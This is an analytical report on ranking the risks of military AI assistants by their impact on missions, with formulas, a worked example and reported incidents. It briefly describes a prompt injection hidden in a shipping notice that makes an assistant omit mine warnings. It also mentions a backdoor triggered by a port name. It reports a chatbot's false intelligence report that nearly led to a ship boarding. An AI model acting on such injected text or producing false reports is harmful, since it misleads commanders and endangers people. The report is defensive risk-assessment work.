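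A list of an AI system's weaknesses and the possible attacks on it is not enough to rank failures by mission impact, because the ranking also depends on what the system's users are doing and what information they hold. Suppose two headquarters run the same assistant and therefore have identical lists. One is about to send ships through a strait. The other has no operation planned, but its document store holds reports from human sources in a hostile capital. A summary that fails to mention mines would be worse than a leaked name for the first headquarters, but the leaked name would be worse for the second.

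Yorkman and Reith describe harms such as compromised intelligence and poor allocation of resources, but they do not tie these harms to a particular mission. To rank them, someone has to specify whose intelligence is compromised, which decision it affects and what other information the commander has.

A list can settle a few comparisons by itself. For any mission, a flaw that lets an intruder read every file in a store is at least as bad as one that exposes a single folder in it. Most of the choices a headquarters faces cannot be settled this way, because a leak, a false statement and a loss of service harm different things. The conclusion applies only to ranking, and an organisation still needs both lists to work out how a failure could happen and how to prevent it.

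### Whether a threat assessment already covers the mission

A supporter of the threat-centric approach could reply that intent is part of any threat. If intelligence shows that an adversary wants to stop the ships from getting through the strait, the headquarters already knows which systems matter most. This is partly right, because a competent adversary will have studied which failures would hurt the mission, and a defender who learned the adversary's plans would benefit from that study.

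Defenders seldom have such information. The Department of War (the newer name for DoD) acknowledges in its *Cyber Table Top Guide* (2026) that intelligence staff often can't provide applicable threat information and that an enemy's intentions are hard to determine. Intelligence on a particular system and mission usually requires new work, so staff have to request it well in advance. The intelligence analyst may also not know how the system works or what data would be useful.

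Even accurate intelligence about an adversary's intent can give the wrong ranking, since the adversary may misjudge what the mission depends on or choose a target because it is easy to attack. Such intelligence also won't reveal mistakes that the model makes without being attacked. The department therefore tells assessors to look for what an opponent could attack to harm the mission, rather than what analysts believe a particular adversary is targeting.

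An assessment can rank risks by impact if it explains how losing each possible target would affect the defender's own tasks. This requires an analysis of the mission, which Yorkman and Reith's list of attacks doesn't include.

### Silva and Jacob's mission-centric assessment

For their two perspectives, Yorkman and Reith cite *Mission-Centric Risk Assessment to Improve Cyber Situational Awareness* (Silva and Jacob, 2018), a conference paper mainly about a gap in existing practice. Silva and Jacob argue that risk assessment should include the mission, because current methods give no explicit support for judging how critical an asset is to it.

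As part of PROTECTIVE, a European Union research project, Silva and Jacob were developing a practical method for many kinds of organisation. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, PROTECTIVE ranks a security team's alerts about possible attacks. The ranking depends on the damage an attack could do to the threatened asset and, through it, to the organisation's business, so alerts about important machines come first.

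Such a ranking needs a way to derive the importance of each asset from the mission. Silva and Jacob's approach involves a mission dependency model, which is a layered map of what relies on what. In the version described by Heinbockel, Noel and Curbo (2016), in *Mission Dependency Modeling for Cyber Situational Awareness*, the layers are mission objectives, tasks, information and cyber assets. An analyst could apply a model of this kind to the planning cell as follows:

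1. State the objective, which is to give the commander two or three workable courses of action in time to choose between them.
2. Divide it into tasks, such as finding out what has changed in the area since yesterday and checking the weather.
3. Write down the information each task needs, such as any new report of mines.
4. Link each piece of information to the assets that supply it, including the document store, the assistant and the software that copies shipping notices from the internet.
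5. Trace the links upwards from each asset to see which tasks would stop or suffer without it. An asset is critical if an essential task needs it and nothing can replace it.
6. When an alert arrives, use the criticality of the affected asset to decide how urgent the alert is.

The result may differ from first impressions. The copying software may prove more critical than the language model if the analyst can read the original reports when the assistant fails, but nobody else at the headquarters receives mine warnings when the copying software fails.

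Silva and Jacob presented work in progress, so their paper is good evidence that the gap exists but not that their method closes it. Methods that end in a criticality rating also have a limitation, which Mancini and his co-authors encountered while working on Norway's version. A rating shows how important something is to a mission, but not why or in what way. Someone who knows only that the planning cell's assistant is "critical" can't tell whether to protect its secrecy, its speed or its accuracy.

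To supply the missing reasons, Mancini and colleagues attach measurable conditions, which they call attributes, to each military capability. The 10-second limit on radar reports is one. Another is that if a unit on a battlefield network has to operate on its own for a day, its encryption keys must remain valid for at least 24 hours. Conditions like these let an organisation weigh security against usefulness. If the planners need the morning page by eight o'clock and the assistant finishes it at seven, a half-hour safety check does not affect the mission. Mancini and colleagues describe this work as early and expect that good measures may be hard to define. Two conditions in their own example can conflict. They would accept the loss of up to 20 per cent of the radars, but they also require at least one radar to detect any object that enters the airspace, and the lost radars could be the only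 ones covering a particular area.

### RAND's cyber mission thread analysis

The US Air Force has far more systems than it can examine closely. The RAND study *Cyber Mission Thread Analysis* (Snyder, Bodine-Baron and colleagues, 2022) found that even a narrowly defined mission requires a vast number of systems, each with many potential vulnerabilities. The study treats mission impact as the most important factor in deciding whether to reduce or accept the risk of a cyber attack on a weapon system, so it uses mission impact to choose which systems to examine closely.

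Their analysis follows a mission thread, the ordered chain of steps, people and systems by which a military task is carried out. It works from the top down:

1. The analysts define the mission without naming any system. For the planning cell, they would write "learn what has changed since yesterday", not "run the assistant".
2. They draw the thread, showing all the key elements of the mission.
3. They add the systems that support each element.
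4. They use several criteria of mission criticality to pick out the systems of greatest concern.
5. They investigate vulnerabilities and threats in detail for those systems only.
6. They update the analysis as the mission, the systems and the threats change.

Defining the mission without naming systems makes it easier to notice other ways of doing the job. If the analysts defined it as "run the assistant", any failure of the assistant would by definition be a mission failure. They also reverse the usual order by considering weaknesses and attacks, which make up all of Yorkman and Reith's framework, only at step 5.

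The screening in step 4 doesn't have to be exact. Mayer and Snyder (2022) describe its goal as triage in *Cyber mission thread analysis: an implementation guide for process planning and execution*, a companion to the RAND study. Every mission-critical system must rank high, but it does no great harm if some others do too. Suppose a mission uses 200 systems, of which 10 are critical. A rough screen that selects 30, including all 10, makes analysts examine 20 systems unnecessarily but spares them the other 170. A screen that selects only 9, all critical, saves more work but is worse, because nobody will examine the tenth critical system.

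A backup may protect less against attack than against accidental failure. Suppose each of two servers breaks down on 1 per cent of days. If the breakdowns are independent, both will be down on only one day in 10,000. But if the servers run the same software, an attacker who can disable one can probably disable the other in the same way, so the second adds little protection. Snyder and colleagues conclude that redundancy does not make a mission robust against cyber attack, because redundant components share vulnerabilities. They recommend considering "cyber separability" instead, which means, roughly, whether a single attack could defeat both the system and its substitute. A second copy of the planning cell's assistant would fail this test. An analyst who reads the original reports would be a better substitute, although a forged report could still deceive both the analyst and the assistant.

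A mission can also fail when every component works. For example, an adversary who manipulates command and control, the process by which commanders receive information and issue orders, can send a force to the wrong place. Snyder and colleagues point out that engineers' safety techniques don't normally capture this kind of failure. They recommend diagrams that show the sequence of functions in the mission as a whole and inside each system. For the planning cell, such a diagram could show how a false line in a shipping notice might get into the morning page and affect the commander's decision.

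Snyder and colleagues deal with time mainly by separating work that stays valid from work that goes out of date. The need to know about mines will probably outlast several generations of software, while the list of systems that meet it may change every year. This separation saves effort from one assessment to the next. Hour-to-hour changes during an operation are a different problem. *Mission Models for Cyber-Resilient Military Operations*, a MITRE paper, treats resilience as a matter of time, in which staff need to notice when events depart from the plan and discard data that is no longer relevant to the mission. A thread drawn months before an operation can record that the mine reports matter before the ships sail, but someone still has to track the sailing time as it changes.

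RAND's method is a prototype, and Snyder and colleagues recommend that the Air Force verify and validate it by testing it on a variety of missions. They designed it to assess attacks on weapon systems, so an organisation that wanted to include a model's unprovoked errors would have to add them. They also want the method to be simple enough for commanders to follow, because decision-makers who don't understand an analysis often fall back on intuition.

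### The Pentagon's definitions and procedure

DoD's current rules put mission impact at the centre of cyber risk assessment. The Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), a manual in force since 25 February, defines a mission-based cyber risk assessment as the process of identifying, estimating, assessing and prioritising risks "based on impacts on DoW operational missions" that result from cyber effects on the systems in use. It does not separately define "cyber risk to mission", a phrase Garstka used in 2019. A mission-critical function is one whose compromise would make the system less effective at its core mission.

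The *Cyber Table Top Guide*, dated 5 March 2026, defines cyber risk as the potential for an unwanted outcome, as determined by the likelihood that a particular threat would exploit a particular vulnerability, together with the consequences. Yorkman and Reith's categories help to assess the likelihood, which depends partly on weaknesses and attackers, but information about the consequences has to come from another source.

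The word "exploit" does not apply well to a hallucination that nobody provoked. The manual's definition of a cyberspace threat is broader and includes unintended events, so an assessor can justify including such errors. An assessor who read only the guide's definition of cyber risk might leave them out.

One way to carry out the assessment is a cyber table top, an exercise resembling a war game. It normally has four stages:

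1. In preparation, organisers choose a mission and the systems to examine. They need an analysis that breaks the mission into critical tasks and identifies the equipment, software and data that support those tasks.
2. In the exercise, an operational team explains how it would carry out the mission, and an opposing team presents cyber attacks designed to stop it. A control team runs the event.
3. In the analysis, participants rate each attack for likelihood and mission impact and usually plot it on a grid with five levels of each.
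4. In the report, they rank their recommendations for the people who decide what to fix, test or accept.

The Department of War allows a simplified version in which participants assume a highly capable adversary who knows the system well. This avoids waiting for intelligence, but it removes most differences in adversaries' intent and capability from the ranking. The exercise covers a representative set of plausible attacks, not every possible one, so the department expects later tests to check the findings and fill gaps.

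### Attempts to include AI

Official guidance increasingly links AI testing to missions, but no complete mission-impact assessment of a defence language model appears to be public. In DoD's 2025 guide to cybersecurity for AI systems, the required level of secrecy, accuracy and availability depends partly on the system's mission function and mission impact. The guide includes no procedure for measuring that impact, so its users must take it from another assessment.

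Work on cyber testing has begun to fill the gap. In July 2025, CSIAC, a Pentagon information centre for cybersecurity, listed the appendices to a cyber testing guidebook (CSIAC, 2025). One covers mission-based cyber risk assessments, and another, on AI-enabled systems, was planned for that August. The 2026 manual applies to all the department's systems and defines data poisoning, so AI components are within its scope.

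The Department of Defense has also issued more general guidance on testing AI. Its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) addresses the particular challenges of testing AI during development. Its *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) comes closer to mission thread analysis. In the process it describes, testers first break down both the mission and the system, then build up evidence through repeated tests. The department warns in this guidebook that AI components with inner workings that testers can't inspect perform unpredictably in untested scenarios. An assessor can therefore map a mission thread in the usual way and still not know how the AI will behave at one of the steps.

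Ordinary accuracy scores may not help much in assessing mission impact. The think tank CNAS (2025) cautions that technical measures of an AI module may not correlate directly with operational performance. A model could summarise 99 per cent of reports correctly and fail on the few that matter for choosing the route. DARPA's SABER tests may eventually provide direct evidence of operational effects for vehicles and drones.

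Although no assessments are public, some may have been made. The department advises holding a cyber table top at the Secret level while the sensitivity of its findings is uncertain, even if the documents used in it are unclassified. An assessment describing a way to mislead a headquarters through its AI assistant would be among the least likely to be published.

### Staff time and knowledge

The department describes the cyber table top as lightweight and cheaper than other mission-based methods, but preparation alone typically takes 30 to 60 days. The opposing team should have four to eight members, and its leader must have a background in both attack and defence and have taken part in earlier exercises. The operational team needs people who use, maintain, defend and build the system. An event with more than 25 participants should have at least four notetakers. Three working meetings follow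 the event. Snyder and colleagues say RAND's method takes no more than a few months, but Mayer and Snyder warn that it involves enough people to require substantial coordination.

Assessing mission impact requires knowledge that is spread across people who rarely work together. A pilot or planner knows what the mission needs, an engineer knows how the system works, and a security specialist knows how to attack it. In *Wing-Level Mission Assurance for a Cyber-Contested Environment*, Snyder, Mayer and colleagues (2021) found that training also had to improve. They recommended helping Air Force students move from simple classroom examples to the complicated missions of a real wing, and temporarily sending field teams or providing remote help.

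These demands have slowed adoption in Canada. Its defence researchers built a tool that links missions to capabilities, functions and systems, and the Royal Canadian Air Force now uses it. Mancini and colleagues report four obstacles: little interest in the process within the defence organisation, standards that set objectives but no specific methods for meeting them, too much data for ordinary office software, and confusion about who was responsible for what. The lack of specific methods is a particular problem in defence, where cybersecurity experts are scarce. All the organisations that tried the tool found it hard to describe how their missions depended on their systems, but what they learned about those systems was useful in day-to-day management, which offsets some of the effort.

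Software can reduce the clerical work. *Ensuring U.S. Air Force Operations During Cyber Attacks Against Combat Support Systems* (Snyder, Hart and colleagues, 2015) describes an earlier RAND method that ran in Microsoft Excel and required no special cyber expertise. Mancini and colleagues found that spreadsheets became unmanageable as the data grew, so a spreadsheet may suit a first screening better than a permanent record. Experts usually build mission models by hand, but *Towards Automated Cyber Mission Modelling* proposes building them partly from data.

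DoD already has a program that takes synchronised notes, calculates risk scores and drafts reports, and it is developing a library of attack scenarios for assessors to reuse. Assessors will still have to judge the likelihood and mission impact of each scenario for their own case. For example, the planning cell could learn from the library how someone hid an instruction in a document elsewhere, but not what the missing information would have meant to its own commander.

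These costs conflict with the department's ambitions. Its 2026 manual extends mission-based assessment to all systems, including prototypes and systems in service that undergo certain changes. Snyder and colleagues judged it impractical to assess every system and mission comprehensively even in the Air Force alone. Assessing all systems is therefore workable only if most assessments are brief and detailed work is reserved for systems selected by an initial screening.

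Screening requires someone to accept leaving a known flaw unfixed, which can be hard to defend after an incident. Air University, the Air Force's centre for professional military education, lists open research questions about how officials could justify monitoring a low-impact risk instead of fixing it at once, and how to show how much the hours spent on security work reduce mission risk.

The supplier's updates could be the planning cell's biggest recurring expense. If the supplier replaced the model every few months, a full exercise might barely finish before the model it covered was obsolete. Because RAND separates the stable parts from the changing ones, the cell could keep its mission description and repeat only the work on the assistant. It would need to revise that description when the planners changed how they used the morning page, for example by no longer reading the reports behind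 it.

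## From model failure to mission failure: a worked example

This section uses an invented case to show how a model's error can become a failed mission, because no public mission-impact assessment of a defence language model is available. A headquarters is preparing to resupply a coastal garrison. Trucks will carry half the supplies over a bridge on the main supply route, and ships will carry the rest through a strait.

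### From the morning page to the road

The planning cell's assistant writes that the bridge "remains passable" and cites a real report, which is five weeks old. A flood has since destroyed the bridge. The error then passes through several hands:

1. The analyst may open the cited report, notice its date and delete the sentence. Suppose this happens 60 per cent of the time.
2. The planner compares the page with maps, weather forecasts and reports from other units. Heavy rain upstream might prompt a question about the bridge. Suppose the planner catches half of the errors that the analyst missed.
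3. The convoy's commander may call a unit near the river before setting off. Suppose this catches half of what is left.
4. If nobody has asked, the trucks reach a river they can't cross and turn back to take a longer road. The garrison gets its supplies two days late.

The chance that somebody catches the error in time is 1 − (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 90 per cent.

The error becomes harder to recognise as it is passed on. On the morning page it is a sentence with a reference, which a reader can check. In the plan it is a driving time of six hours, and in the convoy's orders it is only a departure time. The error also takes longer to correct, since fixing it may take the planner a morning, compared with a minute for the analyst. But a wrong sentence doesn't always matter. If the planner had already chosen the longer road for other reasons, the bridge's location would not have affected the route.

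### Ranking three risks

The headquarters can compare different failures by their expected loss:

expected loss = *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*

*p* is the chance that the failure occurs in one planning cycle, which lasts one day at this headquarters. *d* is the chance that somebody catches it in time. *L* is the mission loss if nobody does, measured as the number of days' delay the commander would accept to avoid that loss, so that different kinds of loss can be compared.

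All the figures in the table are invented. The hallucination about the bridge causes a two-day delay. The prompt injection, a sentence hidden in a shipping notice, makes the assistant leave out reports of mines. If a ship then hits a mine, the commander counts that as 20 days of delay. The data leak puts a human source's name on a page that goes to people with no right to see it, and losing the source counts as 10 days.

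| Risk | *p* | *d* | *L* in the operation | Expected loss in the operation | *L* in an exercise | Expected loss in an exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.05 | 0.9 | 2 | 0.010 | 0.5 | 0.0025 |
| Prompt injection | 0.002 | 0.3 | 20 | 0.028 | 0.5 | 0.0007 |
| Data leakage | 0.001 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.005 | 10 | 0.005 |

Prompt injection has the largest expected loss in the operation, about 40 minutes of delay per cycle compared with 14 for hallucination. Hitting a mine causes more delay than taking a detour, and a missing warning is hard to catch because it leaves nothing on the page to check. Hallucination is 25 times as frequent, and it still causes more errors after people have checked the page, with one uncaught error in 200 cycles compared with one in about 700 for prompt injection. A headquarters that counted incidents rather than expected delay would therefore work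 on hallucination first.

A month later, the headquarters uses the same assistant for a training exercise. No trucks or ships move, so a bad route or a missing mine report wastes half a day of training. But the document store still holds real reports, and a leaked name would endanger a real person. Leakage now has the largest expected loss, and prompt injection has the smallest. An enemy might not attack an exercise at all, which would further lower the expected loss from injection.

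The two cases differ only in the task; the model and each risk's category in Yorkman and Reith's framework are the same. The figures are invented, and different ones would give different rankings, so the example doesn't show that prompt injection is the greatest danger to any real headquarters.

### The Chinese cargo ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an AI error apparently got much further than the planner's desk. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, described for CNN an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* gives the sequence, which CNN had from four anonymous sources:

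1. A Special Operations Command analyst questioned a chatbot about the ship's manifest, its list of cargo. The chatbot drew on classified intercepts as well as open sources.
2. It wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear components.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the finding into an intelligence report, which went out across the military.
4. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft took off.
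5. Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely, discovered the chatbot's mistake and called the boarding off.

According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, the report was formatted like any other, and commanders treated it as accurate. The same thing happened to the sentence about the bridge once it was turned into a driving time. People are more likely to doubt a chatbot's answer on a screen than a document in the standard format, because they have trusted earlier documents that looked like it.

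The whole account rests on CNN's sources. Neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific special operations command, which supplied the underlying intelligence, commented. AFP's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* notes that CNN did not specify what the ship was carrying or where it was bound, but Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* gives Iran as the components' supposed destination. CNN also could not determine whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. It is therefore impossible to tell whether the model invented the cargo, misread a technical term, or followed a leading question from the analyst.

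One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and thought it "almost started a war". The second remark is an opinion about what China would have done, and nobody can check it. Another source said similar hallucinations had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community but gave no number, so the case does not help us estimate *p*.

If the account is accurate, it exposes a gap in the formula, which treats an error that somebody catches as free. The US military caught this one, but only after it had committed aircraft and boarding teams. A fuller version adds *c*, the average cost of an error that somebody catches:

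expected loss = *p* × [(1 − *d*) × *L* + *d* × *c*]

For the bridge, an average of 0.05 days lost, or just over an hour, would raise the expected loss from 0.010 to about 0.012. The increase is small because the analyst catches most of these errors early. It would be much larger in an organisation that usually noticed them when aircraft were already in the air.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles destroyed an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times. Iranian officials put the death toll at 168.

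Some facts don't depend on anonymous sources. The school stood on land that had been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. Commercial satellite images show walls and entrances separating it from the compound by 2017, and painted play areas in 2018. The school also had a website. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces carried out the strike, that they were reckless about the risk of hitting a civilian building, and that the attack was a war crime. The mission also concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The US State Department rejected the findings, and the US government has not publicly accepted responsibility.

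The account of how the school became a target comes mainly from unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. They told Bloomberg that a military intelligence database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. One analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the database. Staff loaded the old record into the Maven Smart System with other possible targets, and the site became a recommended target for the first day. Maven allowed staff to do much of the work on target lists in minutes rather than hours.

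The officials also blamed cuts to the teams that work to prevent civilian harm. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and none of these specialists reviewed the site. It is unclear whether a review would have caught the error.

How much AI contributed is in dispute. The officials said that some personnel relied on it too heavily. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Former military officials, quoted by Semafor and then in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), blamed people rather than AI. War on the Rocks (2026) reports that an algorithm identified the target, but The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) notes that the available reporting does not establish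 that AI independently chose it.

The UN mission gave another reason for the strike: intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Both accounts could be true, because a report that a commander is in a building is easier to believe if the database lists the building as military. The Pentagon's report might settle the matter, but in October officials intended to withhold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

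If the officials' account is right, the software worked as designed but passed on a record that, like the report about the bridge, was no longer true. That would rule out both a hallucination and an attack as the cause. Military Times gives Maven's accuracy in identifying objects as roughly 60 per cent, but better image recognition would have helped only if somebody had used it to check the database.

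The case also shows a limit of ranking by expected loss. A commander can compare a lost ship with a lost week, but can't sensibly measure the deaths of 123 children in days of delay, and the law of war doesn't allow a commander to treat those deaths like any other loss. For failures of this kind, a headquarters needs a threshold that it will not cross, as Khlaaf and Myers West argue, and should use the ranking only for risks below that threshold.

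### How far people trust the output

Of the three quantities in the formula, *d* is probably the hardest to know, because it depends on what people do when they are busy. Small changes in it matter most for errors that people usually catch. A fall in *d* from 0.9 to 0.8 doubles the number of hallucinations that get through, while a fall from 0.3 to 0.2 increases successful injections by only a seventh. In the example, hallucination and prompt injection have the same expected loss when people catch 72 per cent of hallucinations. If people catch fewer, hallucination has the higher expected loss.

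A headquarters' detection rate could fall below 72 per cent without anyone becoming careless. If the planner and the convoy's commander know that an analyst has already checked the page, they may reasonably spend their time on something else. That would leave only the analyst's check, which catches 60 per cent of errors. The expected loss from hallucination would then rise to 0.04, four times the original figure and above prompt injection's 0.028.

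Something similar may have happened before the Minab strike. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said that some Central Command personnel expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information, but the officials could not explain where that expectation came from. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data, but that people who use such tools often understand this differently. Nobody was checking for stale records if the analysts relied on the software to catch them and the company relied on the analysts.

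Palantir has since added a function that rechecks the underlying intelligence, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. The function should raise *d* for outdated records. It also gives staff more reason to expect a warning, so they may look less carefully at the records it misses.

Other evidence supports this but is no more exact. According to War on the Rocks, officers in Gaza reported spending only 20 seconds on a target identified by an algorithm. That is too short to open a source document, although the figure doesn't show how many errors the officers missed. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune* reports that several of CNN's sources thought younger analysts in particular were likely to trust the tools without questioning them enough. *Technical, Organisational, And Strategic Dimensions In Defence-Critical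 Contexts* cites research in which people who often used AI for a task became worse at it, and compares this with the loss of navigation skills after the spread of GPS. Analysts who stop writing summaries themselves may likewise become worse at noticing what is missing from one.

These are mostly people's impressions of their colleagues, and none gives a value for *d*. The planning cell could measure its own by planting known errors in some of the morning pages, with a supervisor ready to remove any that got through. The test would have to be fairly large. If the staff caught 18 of 20 planted errors, the best estimate would be 90 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 68 to 99 per cent, and a value at the lower end would reverse the ranking. The staff would also have to not know which days had planted errors, since people check more carefully when they expect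 a test.

### Units that share a model

So far the example has involved one headquarters. Suppose that three use similar assistants, and that each assistant makes a serious error in 5 per cent of planning cycles. If the errors are independent, all three go wrong in the same cycle with probability

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125

or once in 8,000 cycles. If every error comes from a fault that the three assistants share, the probability is 0.05, or once in 20 cycles. Reality probably lies in between, but even a little sharing makes a large difference. If a tenth of each assistant's errors come from a common fault and the rest are independent, all three fail together about once in 200 cycles, which is 40 times as often as with full independence.

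Testing each headquarters separately would not reveal this, because the error rate at each is 5 per cent in every case. The difference appears when the headquarters depend on one another. If one believes the bridge is standing and the other two know it isn't, somebody will probably correct the mistake by telephone. If all three have the same wrong sentence, a call will seem to confirm it.

Military AI assistants are likely to share faults. Every organisation that uses a model inherits the flaws in its training data, as Alhajjar and colleagues found, and millions of US defence personnel have access to the same few models through GenAI.mil. Tools with different names may also be similar, as a former senior US official told CNN that the government's internal tools were mostly copies of commercial ones with superficial changes. Even models from different companies can err in the same direction.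 All four models that Choi and colleagues tested overstated Western support for failed UN resolutions. This evidence does not show how often military assistants would fail together. Measuring that would require a joint test of several headquarters using the same questions.

People can also make the same error when they rely on the same faulty data. In the officials' account of Minab, the whole targeting process relied on one uncorrected record. Under US doctrine, that process traditionally involves intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders, but their checks are not independent if they all rely on the same record. Even a competent lawyer who assesses whether a strike on a military compound is lawful will give the wrong answer if the building is a school.

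Shared infrastructure also links units. RAND's *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026), a study of command and control for the UK Foreign Office, notes that much of the computing and telecommunications infrastructure involved is civilian-owned and outside the armed forces' direct control. War on the Rocks describes worries in London that the United States could cut off models that British forces rely on. Every British unit using those models would then lose them on the same day.

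Using several different models would reduce the overlap, but it would also require more testing and make the rules less even. The US military already has some of this variety, because its organisations use different systems with different safeguards. Analysts and officials told CNN that no single set of guidelines governs their use, so the systems may not be checked consistently enough for the variety to be useful.

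### An enemy who can choose the day

A flood doesn't know when the convoy leaves. An enemy may, and this makes averages misleading. Suppose the headquarters sends ships through the strait on one day in ten. A missing mine report costs 20 days of delay on a sailing day and half a day at other times, so the average *L* is 2.45. With the same average *p* as before, 0.002, and the same *d*, multiplying the averages gives an expected loss of

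0.002 × 0.7 × 2.45 ≈ 0.0034

per day. This is correct if attacks fall on random days. An enemy who saves every attempt for sailing days makes *p* equal to 0.02 on those days and zero on the others. The average *p* is still 0.002, but the expected loss is now

0.1 × 0.02 × 0.7 × 20 = 0.028

per day, about eight times as much. In general, the average of a product is

average of (*p* × *L*) = average *p* × average *L* + covariance of *p* and *L*

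The covariance is positive when attacks are more likely at times when they would do more harm. A headquarters that simply multiplies the average likelihood of an attack by the average harm leaves out this covariance.

An enemy can't always time an attack so well. Whoever writes the shipping notice doesn't control when the assistant retrieves it and may not know the sailing date. But ships loading in a harbour are hard to hide, and some attacks don't require a date. For example, a backdoor triggered by the port's name would activate when the planners began to ask about that port.

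An attacker can also choose which stage of an operation to target. *Technical, Organisational, And Strategic Dimensions In Defence-Critical Contexts* describes work by Chen and colleagues (2022) on altered images that deceive recognition software during the "find" and "fix" stages of a strike, when forces detect a target and establish its position. An error at these stages can distort all the later ones. This is an argument about where an attack would do most damage, and there is no public evidence that an enemy has timed an attack on a military language model in this way. There is also no mention of an attacker in the reporting on the Chinese ship and the school.

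Accidents are also unevenly spread. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, and officials told Bloomberg that the demand for an overwhelming assault had left less time to finalise them. When an important operation leaves people less time to check, *d* falls just as *L* rises. An average *d* from quiet weeks would therefore understate the risk from hallucination on a sailing day, even with no enemy. To avoid both errors, the headquarters could calculate the expected loss for each phase of an operation, using that phase's values of *p*, *d* and *L*.

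### Old weaknesses, larger consequences

The worked example bears on a disagreement about what makes military AI different. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (2026) argues that military AI differs from existing cyber risks in the consequences of interference, rather than in the kind of vulnerabilities it creates. Once an alliance relies on AI to see, decide and act under pressure, interference with the data, models or computing power can affect all three activities.

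The two reported incidents partly support this. Armed forces acted on false reports and old records long before they had chatbots. In August 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after US forces misidentified their target. If the officials' account of Minab is right, the original weakness was an uncorrected database, and Maven contributed by helping staff get through a very large number of targets quickly.

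Whether AI's weaknesses are "new in kind" depends on how broadly one defines "kind". Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, but only SQL injection has a complete fix. An engineer would consider that a difference in kind, but a commander who only wants to know whether outsiders can interfere with a system might not. Hallucination fits the Atlantic Council's comparison least well, because a conventional database may hold a false record but does not generate a new one to fill a gap.

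The claim about consequences is the more useful half for setting priorities, and it agrees with the example, in which changing *L* alone reversed the ranking. The difference also involves *d*, since the Atlantic Council finds that the speed and opacity of AI leave more room for human error and misperception. The Council considers people the most vulnerable element, ahead of data, algorithms and computing power, because they can be deceived, have biases and may lose skills as they delegate tasks.

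These findings come from a project with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist that used expert interviews, scenario exercises, a survey of technology trends and a closed workshop in Washington. These methods can show what informed people worry about and why, but they can't establish that people fail more often than software. That comparison is also hard to make because many failures involve both.

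The Atlantic Council advises NATO to maintain the ability to pass information over secondary systems that staff have rehearsed, instead of making a digital copy of every existing procedure. Following this advice would change the figures in the example without any change to the model. The planning cell could ask a duty officer to read the port authority's mine warnings to the ships by radio every evening. If the warnings reached the ships nine times out of ten, regardless of what the assistant had written, the expected loss from prompt injection would fall from 0.028 to 0.0028. Hallucination, at 0.010, would then be the first risk to work on. The radio call would take a few minutes a day, but the headquarters would have to keep making it even during the months when the morning page was right.
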